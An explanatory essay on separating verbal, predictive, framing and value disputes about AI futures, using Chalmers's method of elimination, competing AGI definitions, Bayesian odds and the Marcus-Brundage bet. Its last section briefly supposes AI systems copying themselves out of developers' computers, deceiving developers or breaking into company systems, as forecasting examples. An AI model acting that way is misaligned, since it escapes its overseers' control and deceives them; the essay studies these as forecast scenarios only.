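# Telling verbal disagreements from predictive ones in debates about AI futures

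## In what ways can two people disagree about the future of AI?

Researchers, forecasters, company heads and officials have long disagreed about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, how quickly, and whether people will be able to control it. Some of these disagreements are about events, as when one person expects something to happen by a certain date and another doesn't. In other cases both people expect much the same events but differ over what to call them, what to compare them with or what anyone should do about them. The two kinds of disagreement sound alike to outsiders, and the people arguing don't always know which kind they are having.

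Perhaps the best-known example of an argument in which both sides agree about what happens comes from *Pragmatism* (1907), by the American philosopher William James. He recalls returning from a walk to find his camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree to see it, but it moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the party was evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel, and wanted James to break the tie.

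He told them it depended on what they meant by "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if that means being to the north of it, then to the east, south and west. The man doesn't go round it if that means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it, because its belly faces him the whole time. The campers had never disagreed about where the man and the squirrel were, and most accepted that there was nothing left to argue about. One or two thought his answer was a dodge and said they meant plain English "round".

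James drew a test from the story. A dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference which side was right. He also cited the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought his colleagues' quarrel over the inner structure of certain compounds was as empty as an argument over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. Ostwald said that no experiment could come out differently depending on which side was right. But this is hard to know. People may not have thought of the experiment yet, or the difference may show up only decades later, as is common in arguments about AI.

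Two people can disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived and still make the same predictions. AGI roughly means AI with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. When the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Two colleagues who read this news might disagree about whether AGI is here, yet both expect that over the next year the models will take over more of their office's coding and paperwork, that the models will still make the odd absurd mistake, and that the firm will probably hire fewer juniors.

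The first colleague uses "AGI" as the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas does. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The second colleague follows ARC Prize, a group that builds tests of AI, whose *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to pick up any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Two people could hold these different definitions and still make identical forecasts.

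The public argument was similar. ARC Prize tested Astra on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. In a run with that software, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, having warned when it launched the test that a top score would not prove that. Neither side disputed the score. The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both announced that AGI had arrived without naming a definition or a test.

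People who give different dates for AGI may only be using the term differently. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. Brockman's date is "now". Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, while Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in a remark that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The two men could agree about everything Astra can do and still give different dates.

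### Some vocabulary, and the two camps

Most of the other disputes depend on a few terms. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, including in situations their developers never tested. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it will take and how smooth it will be. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

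Broadly, one camp expects rapid and dangerous change. Its members think AI may soon do most intellectual work, including AI research, and that alignment may not keep up. To illustrate the scale of this change, Qureshi (2026) begins *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* with hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago, who could not have pictured a city of millions or a flying machine. The other camp expects gradual, or at least manageable, change. Its members think AI will spread only as fast as firms, laws and habits allow, and that people will deal with problems as they come up.

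In a forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an accurate record on short-term questions) about threats to humanity. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts gave a 3% chance on average that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by that date at around 90%, but they differed over what would follow. The sceptics tended to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while the worried experts expected sudden shifts. The groups also disagreed about how well governments could coordinate. The institute published these figures in 2023, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would answer today.

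The camps are loosely defined, and a person can expect a very fast takeoff and still think alignment will be easy. Some critics reject the terms of the debate. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) regard AGI as a vague label that helps technology companies escape accountability while they collect private and public money.

### Five kinds of disagreement

It helps to separate five things that people may be doing when they disagree about AI.

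- In a verbal dispute, the parties use a word differently, and the dispute ends or shrinks once they drop the word. Example: two people agree on every task that Astra can and cannot do, and argue over whether it is AGI.
- In a near-term predictive dispute, they give different probabilities to something that they could observe within a few years. Example: one person gives a 70% chance, and another 20%, that a large bank will run its customer service without human staff by the end of 2028.
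- In a long-term predictive dispute, their forecasts match for the next few years and part later. Example: two people expect the same things of 2027 and 2028, but one puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.1%.
- In a framing dispute, they accept the same forecasts and differ over comparison, emphasis or what deserves attention. Example: both expect AI to change work about as much as electricity did, and one dwells on how well society absorbed electricity while the other dwells on the trades it wiped out.
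- In a dispute over values or policy, they agree on what would happen and differ over what is worth doing. Example: both think that training ever larger models carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and would speed up medicine by a decade, and only one of them would go ahead.

The definition of a verbal dispute is slightly simplified from *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers. His main test is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. He adds that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is arguing. "AGI has arrived" is a verbal matter between the two colleagues at lunch, but it would be a factual one between two people who share a definition and disagree about what Astra can do.

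Framing disputes are easy to mistake for verbal ones because in both, the two sides make the same forecasts. In a framing dispute, however, they also understand each other's words. Policy arguments can be misread too, because many of them rest on unstated disagreements about what will happen. For example, two people who argue over whether to pause AI development may really disagree about whether other countries would observe the pause.

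Most real disputes are partly verbal and partly predictive. Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal when it comes partly from a difference over meaning and partly from a difference over facts, and the dispute over Astra fits that description. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He made an easily checked prediction that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and offered to eat his hat if nobody did.

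In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, objects to the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She asks why economic value should set the threshold when care and ethical judgement count too, a question no test of Astra could answer. Hanna and Bender combine the two kinds of complaint. They say the term refers to no particular imminent technology, which is partly a forecast, and that its definitions suit the people who profit from it, which is a charge about power.

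Chalmers notes that agreement can also be merely verbal. Two people may both say that AGI will arrive by 2030 but have different events in mind. This is probably harder to spot than a verbal disagreement, because people who seem to agree are less likely to look for a misunderstanding.

### What an observation can settle

How much should an event change anyone's mind? Suppose an onlooker is weighing two views of the future, A and B. Her odds are the probability she gives to A being right, divided by the probability she gives to B. When something happens that bears on the question, she should revise them by this rule:

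posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before the event, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if A is right, divided by its probability if B is right. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of A is its old probability times the probability of the event if A is right, divided by the overall probability of the event. The same formula holds for B, and dividing the first by the second cancels the overall probability of the event and gives the rule.

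Suppose view A gave an event a 60% chance, view B gave it 20%, and the event happens. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, so the odds in favor of A triple. If one of the two views must be right, an onlooker who started at even odds now puts 75% on A. An onlooker who started with 20% on A, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and still reasonably leans toward B. If the event had not happened, the odds in favor of A would have halved, because A gave that outcome 40% and B gave it 80%.

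Now suppose both views gave the event a 60% chance. The ratio is 1 whether it happens (60/60) or not (40/40), so the odds don't change. The event is no evidence for A over B, even if it is spectacular and A's supporters had been predicting it for years.

Small differences in probability don't help much either. If A says 60% and B says 55%, the ratio is about 1.09, so 13 such events would all have to happen to move the odds as far as the single event in the first example. Each would also have to be separate evidence, since two test scores that always rise together count roughly as one.

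The same arithmetic shows how far apart the tournament's groups were. A 0.38% chance of extinction is odds of about 1 to 262, and a 3% chance is about 1 to 32, so a superforecaster would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 8 to move from the first to the second. Two 3-to-1 events would be enough, but only if the superforecaster accepted that each was three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. Such events are hard to find when people from opposite camps can share most of their forecasts for the next few years.

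The parties to a purely verbal dispute expect the same things, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible event, and waiting for the next model won't settle it. They need a definition, or two. After that, the proper response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, according to Cohnitz (2020) in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. The choice of definition still matters when a word has practical consequences, as in the laws and contracts Chalmers mentions. AGI used to be such a case because the term was a trigger in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which gave lawyers good reason to argue about its definition. According to Siegler, Brockman said in September 2026 that the term was no longer a trigger, and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

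Settling a predictive dispute takes an observation, preferably one that the parties choose beforehand, with their probabilities written down. If they differ only about the distant future, the observation may come too late to be useful. Neither a definition nor an observation will settle a dispute over values. Two people who agree that the risk is 2% but disagree about whether to take it may still disagree after all their forecasts come true. They have to persuade each other, bargain or vote.

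## How can one tell whether a dispute turns on the meaning of a word?

Chalmers calls his test for verbal disputes the method of elimination. It has three steps.

1. The parties stop using the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about to begin with.
3. If they find one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal.

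Chalmers gives two easy examples. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they will probably struggle to find anything about Pluto that they disagree on.

The second step is the hard one, because people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others too. Chalmers offers a rough check. If reasonable people would accept the original claim once they agreed that the new sentence was true, and reject it once they agreed that the sentence was false, then their disagreement over the new sentence is part of the original dispute.

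The two colleagues who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can try restating their dispute without "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level". They might ask whether GPT-6 Astra could do a junior accountant's job for a month without help. If one says yes and the other says no, a trial could settle that question, but they also need to ask whether the result would change their minds about AGI. If the doubter would accept that AGI had arrived once Astra got through the month, and the believer would withdraw the claim if Astra failed, their dispute was about whether Astra could do work like accountancy. If the doubter would still deny that it was AGI, they have to keep looking for what they disagree about. If they agree about the accountant's job and about the next twenty questions they try, the dispute was probably about the word.

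Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic and warns that nobody can apply it mechanically. One difficulty is that the new sentence may contain another word that the parties understand differently. "Without help" could be such a phrase if one colleague thinks a manager's weekly check counts as help. The colleagues would then have to ban that phrase too and repeat the steps.

### Subscripts, taboos and sharper definitions

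Many disputes take the form "What is X?", and Chalmers has a shortcut for them called the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom", call the first ability freedom-1 and the second freedom-2, and check whether they still disagree about either. They might, for instance if only one of them thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom-2. But if they agree that freedom-1 brings a weaker sort of responsibility and that freedom-2 would be more valuable, they have little left to argue about.

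People often object that they agree about everything freedom-1 and freedom-2 involve but still disagree about which one is really freedom. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what this disagreement could be about except how people use the word, which a linguist can investigate. He recommends asking what role one wants the thing to play, and then finding out what plays that role. A translator wondering whether to retrain and a biologist wondering when AI could run her laboratory need to watch for different abilities. Neither would learn anything useful from being told which ability should be called AGI.

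The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), a blog post named after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. He also used free will as an example. The two sides would have to describe what they think people have or lack without saying "free will", "choose", "decide" or "responsible". He warned readers against inventing a new word to replace the banned one, because a single label can hide the same confusion. The subscript gambit uses two new labels, but this is probably harmless as long as each abbreviates a written definition, and nobody is likely to forget that "freedom-2" is only an abbreviation.

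The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess preferred to keep the word and narrow its meaning, which he called precization. A new expression is a precization of an old one if every reasonable reading of the new one is also a reasonable reading of the old one, and the old one has at least one more. "AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do" and "AI that can do whatever the best human minds can do" are both precizations of "AGI", but a system could easily satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

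Elimination is usually better than precization for finding out what two people disagree about, because precization requires them to choose a definition, and they can quarrel about that too. Precization is better when the word has to stay, as in a contract or a forecasting question.

### Bedrock

Sometimes the parties find no sentence to disagree about because they have no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. For example, if speakers of a language whose only moral term is "good" ban that term, they can no longer state a moral disagreement, but they may still have one.

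Chalmers thinks a few English terms, possibly including "ought" and "conscious", can produce real disagreements that cannot be restated in simpler terms. Two people could agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behavior and still disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If they ban the word "conscious", they can ask whether the mouse has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these phrases are near-synonyms. If they ban those too, they have no way left to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock disputes, and the concepts behind them bedrock concepts.

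Philosophers disagree about which concepts belong on the list. Daniel Dennett held that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty, but Chalmers disagrees.

Chalmers thinks that people can rarely claim plausibly that a word is bedrock, though anyone losing an argument could try. If two people agree on everything they can say about a vehicle without the word "car", they have no real disagreement left about whether it is a car. "AGI" is much more like "car" than like "conscious", since its usual definitions consist of abilities that people can describe in other words. It is less clear which of the two "understanding" resembles more.

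### When something hangs on the word

The main objection to this is that people can have good reasons to fight over a word, as David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). Two people arguing about whether waterboarding is torture may both know exactly what happens to the prisoner and simply define "torture" differently. Marking the two definitions with subscripts would not settle their argument. People treat prisoners differently depending on what they count as torture, so each side is arguing that everyone ought to use the word its way. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, and they consider it a genuine disagreement even though the speakers mean different things by the word.

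Chalmers accepts much of this. He also uses the example of torture, and says that the word has a power in politics that a philosopher's careful distinctions don't remove. He thinks the astronomers' argument about Pluto was best understood as a dispute over what "planet" ought to mean, given its role in science and culture. He calls such questions "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Cohnitz takes merely verbal disputes less seriously, but he allows that they may be a sign of unclear terminology, which is a problem, though a smaller one than the parties thought they had.

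The best reply is that these disputes are practical and people should argue about them that way. If a bill required a license to train an AGI, a company might insist that its new model isn't one while the regulator insists that it is. They could argue about the definition for years, but they actually disagree about which models should need a license. To settle that, they should discuss what the models can do, what could go wrong and how much a license would slow the company down. If they conclude that any model able to break into a hospital's network unaided should need one, the legislature can put that in the bill and leave out "AGI".

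This works less well once the bill has become law. A judge can't replace the words of a statute with better ones, and has to decide what "AGI" means in it. Campaigners can't make newspapers use subscripts either, so it may be reasonable for them to keep fighting over a word in public. But the outcome of either dispute is not evidence about what an AI system can do, even though a court ruling that Astra is an AGI, for example, might change what OpenAI is allowed to do.

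### AGI-1 to AGI-5

AGI suits the subscript gambit well, because many of the people who forecast it have said what they mean. These five senses were all in use in 2025 and 2026:

- **AGI-1** is a system that people can ask to do an open-ended range of things. This is Agüera y Arcas's sense, in which AGI came with the first large language models.
- **AGI-2** is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls this "minimal AGI" in an interview that The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes.
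- **AGI-3** covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg calls this "full AGI".
- **AGI-4** is the sense in OpenAI's charter, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
- **AGI-5** is a society of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive in this form.

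Two of the five come from Agüera y Arcas. He holds that AGI arrived years ago and also that it may still be on its way. These claims don't contradict each other because he means something different by "AGI" in each.

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is very close to AGI-3. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which very few people could pass. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis and Legg are also two of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute's launch essay also counts a system as AGI only if it can do everything the human brain can do mentally.

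In the autumn of 2026, Agüera y Arcas was saying that AGI had come years earlier, Brockman that it had just come, and Hassabis that it would come in 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year, Hassabis had given a window of three to five years. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved. On 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026).

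Most of this spread disappears once the definitions are fixed. AGI-1 has existed for years, and sceptics can agree to that without changing their views, since they too have seen people ask chatbots for everything from recipes to tax advice. Brockman's "now" comes without a definition, so it can't be matched to a particular subscript.

Legg's 65% is for AGI-2, while Hassabis is forecasting AGI-3. Without that distinction, the two seem to be about a year apart, with Legg slightly more bullish. In the interview that The Decoder describes, Legg expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI after three to six years. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, which is one to five years later than Hassabis expects it. So on a single definition Legg is the more cautious of the two, and their apparent near-agreement was partly verbal.

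Legg may have shortened that interval since the interview, and Hassabis gave a range of years without a probability, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its subject is clearer. A system with the full range of human abilities also has the typical ones, so anyone who expects AGI-3 by 2029 must think AGI-2 is at least as likely by then. The two men probably agree about AGI-2. They seem to disagree about how long AI will take to get from what most people can do to what Einstein could do. That question is close to the dispute over takeoff, where the phrase "slow takeoff" is also ambiguous.

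Other forecasts with similar dates can also differ in what they predict. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by about January 2028. Kanchwala compares this with Hassabis's forecast and notes that the definitions differ. Amodei's standard is higher than AGI-2 because it requires AI to outperform almost everyone, not just match most people. It may be lower than AGI-3 because "almost all tasks" allows for a few things AI still couldn't do, such as discovering relativity.

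A forecaster's own wording can also change. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) complains in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is the old prediction with a later date. But the claim has changed too. The new one leaves out physical work, and it is easier to refute, because a single digital job that people still do better in 2028 would refute it.

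Two opponents can avoid these confusions by writing a definition together, as *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* did for "strong AGI". Or they can drop the single threshold and forecast separate capabilities, such as continual learning, hierarchical planning and creative idea generation, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* suggests. Its author guesses that many people would then give later dates for AGI.

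Suppose AGI needs five capabilities and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of arriving by 2029. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they always arrive together, it is 80%. The true figure is probably in between, since one advance often improves several abilities at once. A person who says "80% for AGI by 2029" without listing the capabilities may not have noticed how much the answer depends on how closely their arrivals are linked.

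### Do language models understand anything?

People who deny that language models "understand" or "reason" may be making different claims. They may be predicting that these models will fail at certain tasks. They may be describing the mechanism, saying that a model retrieves something similar from its training data instead of working out an answer. Or they may be making a claim about meaning, or about the model's inner nature, that would hold even if the model never failed.

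In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender (who also wrote *The Myth of AGI* with Hanna) and Alexander Koller combine a claim about meaning with some predictions. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who message each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies well, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

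The octopus copes well with small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get away with replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help her.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. By meaning they meant the link between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate. They also asked GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, for help with a bear attack. Its advice was useless, and it did badly at completing "Three plus five equals".

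As predictions about what text-trained models could do, these were soon disproved. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3, also on text alone, and in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues found that it got all of its two-digit additions right after seeing a few examples. Chatbots in 2026 can give sensible advice about bears and suggest improvements to the catapult.

Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training data contained something besides form, such as pictures that go with the words. Developers now train models on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code, so a model from 2026 is not a strict counterexample. GPT-3 comes closer, but Bender and Koller could accept every correct sum and still deny that the model knew what "three" meant. The correct sums are evidence against their expectation about tasks, but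 may be no evidence about their claim about meaning.

Claims about mechanism are easier to test than they may seem. If a model can only retrieve, it should do badly on problems whose solutions nobody has published. Mathematicians built a test called First Proof on this idea. Nature reported that ten researchers each contributed a question they had solved in their own work but had not yet published. The Aperiodical (2026), a mathematics site, reported in June that AI showed some progress and that humans solved all the problems. The human result isn't surprising, since the researchers had picked problems they had already solved.

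About six weeks later OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of Astra had solved ten mathematics problems. Mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of any of them for at least ten years. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 and that OpenAI published the results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution, so we can't calculate a success rate. But if nobody had found these solutions before, the model can't have been repeating them from its training data, so the simplest version of the retrieval story is wrong.

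A sceptic can still reply that the model only recombined known techniques, and that this isn't reasoning. The other side can then fairly ask what a system that only recombines techniques will be unable to do. If the sceptic names a task, that prediction can be tested, but if no such task exists, the two sides are arguing about the word "reasoning".

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, has been unusually willing to name specific tasks. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage used *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* to announce a bet on ten of them. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expected rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity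 that Marcus chooses.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it; do the same for new novels; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description |
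| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries (all three with little or no human involvement); turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges chosen by agreement will decide the bet. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. AI can't win with ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on robot hardware. They also clarified the last task after a mathematician raised concerns. The AI has to convert all 20 of 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics, and the proofs may rely only on results in or close to existing formal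 libraries.

At these stakes Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning to break even, because a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2,000 balances a one-in-eleven chance of losing $20,000. The bet is attractive to Marcus if he puts Brundage's chance of winning anywhere below that, so his acceptance reveals very little about what he expects. Both warn readers about this. They have also pledged to donate the money whoever wins, so the bet decides who picks the charities.

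The threshold of eight matters a lot because the first two rows of the table contain only six tasks, so AI also has to manage two from the last row. Brundage could be right about films, novels, games, briefs and software and still lose because AI fails at the screenplay task. He could also lose even if Legg is right about minimal AGI before 2028.

Forecasters seem to have noticed this. In an early round of predictions on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, the site's forecasters put 99% on AI being able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and 90% on the task with the proofs. Someone could expect Marcus to win and still expect most of what Brundage expects, but a couple of years later.

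On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved looked to be "approximately zero". That is one party's count, which the judges don't have to accept, and he made it a day before OpenAI released Astra. On ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, Astra mostly needed fewer moves than the median human player. This is good evidence on the video game task, though the bet covers almost any new game, not only puzzles. OpenAI's ten proofs in Lean are relevant to the last task, but converting a model's own proofs is easier to arrange than converting any 20 that the judges might pick.

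The literary tasks seem further from being achieved. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks some earlier predictions, including one that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a first-rate text adventure game with ten hours of play, or a first-rate visual novel. Two AI models the forecaster consulted agreed that this clearly hadn't happened yet.

On the easier tasks, much of the disagreement is probably about error rates. Marcus puts not making things up first among the things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with. Several of his tasks include this requirement in phrases such as "without hallucinating any cases". Someone who sees a model write nineteen good briefs and invent a case in the twentieth may call the task solved while Marcus calls it unsolved, even though they would agree about all twenty briefs. They could settle on a number, say one invented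 case per thousand briefs, and then disagree about when AI will reach it. "Pulitzer-caliber" is harder to turn into a number, which is one reason the bet needs judges, who will have to interpret the phrase somewhat as a court interprets a contract.

### What no result can settle

Suppose the judges announce in 2028 that AI has passed all ten tasks. Brundage picks the charities, but a critic says that the machine still doesn't understand anything. How could the critic restate that claim without using "understand" or its synonyms?

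A critic who denies that the system understands may mean that it will make bizarre mistakes somewhere outside the ten tasks. The dispute is then still predictive, and the critic should say where those mistakes will occur. The critic may instead mean that the system's words aren't connected to the world in the right way. If both sides agree on all the connections it does have, through images, instruments or conversations with people, and expect the same behavior from it, the dispute is verbal, because they differ only over which connections deserve the name "understanding".

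Or the critic may mean that the system has no experiences. This is a real, bedrock dispute if Chalmers is right about consciousness, but if Dennett is right, nothing is left to dispute once both sides agree on what the system can discriminate, report and so on. Either way, the critic and the believer can give the same probability to every test result, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no benchmark will change their minds. The answer could matter a great deal for whether people owe such a system anything, but it won't help predict what AI will be able to do in 2030.

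## Why can views that clash about 2100 agree about next year?

Two people can disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, mean the same thing by every word, and still expect much the same of next year. To decide which events are worth watching, they should ask two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether they give the event different probabilities, in which case they can use the outcome to score their forecasts against each other. The second is whether the event would change what either of them thinks about 2100. The answer to either question can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

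Suppose Maya gives a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and Tom gives 1%. They consider four things that might happen by the end of 2028.

| Event | Chance of the event (Maya / Tom) | Maya's chance of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Tom's chance of catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself out of its developer's computers and keeps running for a month | 40% / 10% | 29% / 14% | 5.5% / 0.5% |
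| A novel written by AI wins a major literary prize | 30% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 1% / 1% |
| Researchers learn to read a leading model's goals reliably from its inner workings | 30% / 30% | 6% / 26% | 0.3% / 1.3% |
| A large phone maker releases a new AI assistant | 97% / 97% | 20% / 20% | 1% / 1% |

The AI escaping would test Maya's and Tom's forecasts and also change their views about catastrophe. The novel winning a literary prize would only test their forecasts. Maya would deserve credit for having thought it three times as likely as Tom did, but neither of them thinks a literary prize has anything to do with catastrophe. The new phone assistant would neither test their forecasts nor change their views.

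The research breakthrough would change both their views about catastrophe, but it can't reveal which of them is the better forecaster, because they both give it a 30% chance. By Maya's numbers, it has only a 9% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 35% chance in a world that isn't, so it would be very good news to her. Someone who only asks which side predicted the breakthrough would miss this.

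### Four reasons for near-term agreement

Sometimes the two sides differ only about what happens after AI passes some threshold. Two engineers may agree that an old bridge will carry cars but disagree about whether it would carry a freight train. Watching cars cross it for years wouldn't show which of them is right. Similarly, many people who worry about AI expect today's safety methods to work fairly well on systems too weak to resist them, and to fail on systems that are strong enough. Until such systems exist, they expect roughly the same products and blunders as everyone else.

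Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, doubt that a sharp threshold exists. They have a stake in the matter, since their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a while in this middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. If they are right, the two sides probably disagree about how often those fixes will work in the years before 2100.

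A second reason is that people can usually explain a failed prediction without giving up their main belief. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they know that something was wrong but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also came out wrong, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to everything people believe.

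People who argue about AI can keep their views after a failed prediction by adjusting one of their many other assumptions. Suppose Maya expects AI systems to deceive their developers, and a year of tests finds no deception. She can say the models aren't capable enough yet, or the tests were too easy to fool. Or suppose Tom expects AI to remain an obedient tool, and a model breaks into a company's computers. He can say careless engineers gave it bad instructions. Either excuse might be true, as the one about Uranus was.

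Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, offers a way to tell a good excuse from a bad one. He describes a scientific tradition as a "hard core" of central claims inside a "protective belt" of assumptions that its members are willing to change. He thought it normal to protect the core, but he judged a tradition by whether it kept producing surprising predictions that came true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did, after both men were dead. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially advanced society. When it came in Russia, they found an explanation afterwards. Lakatos called a tradition "degenerating" if its members only ever explain events after they happen.

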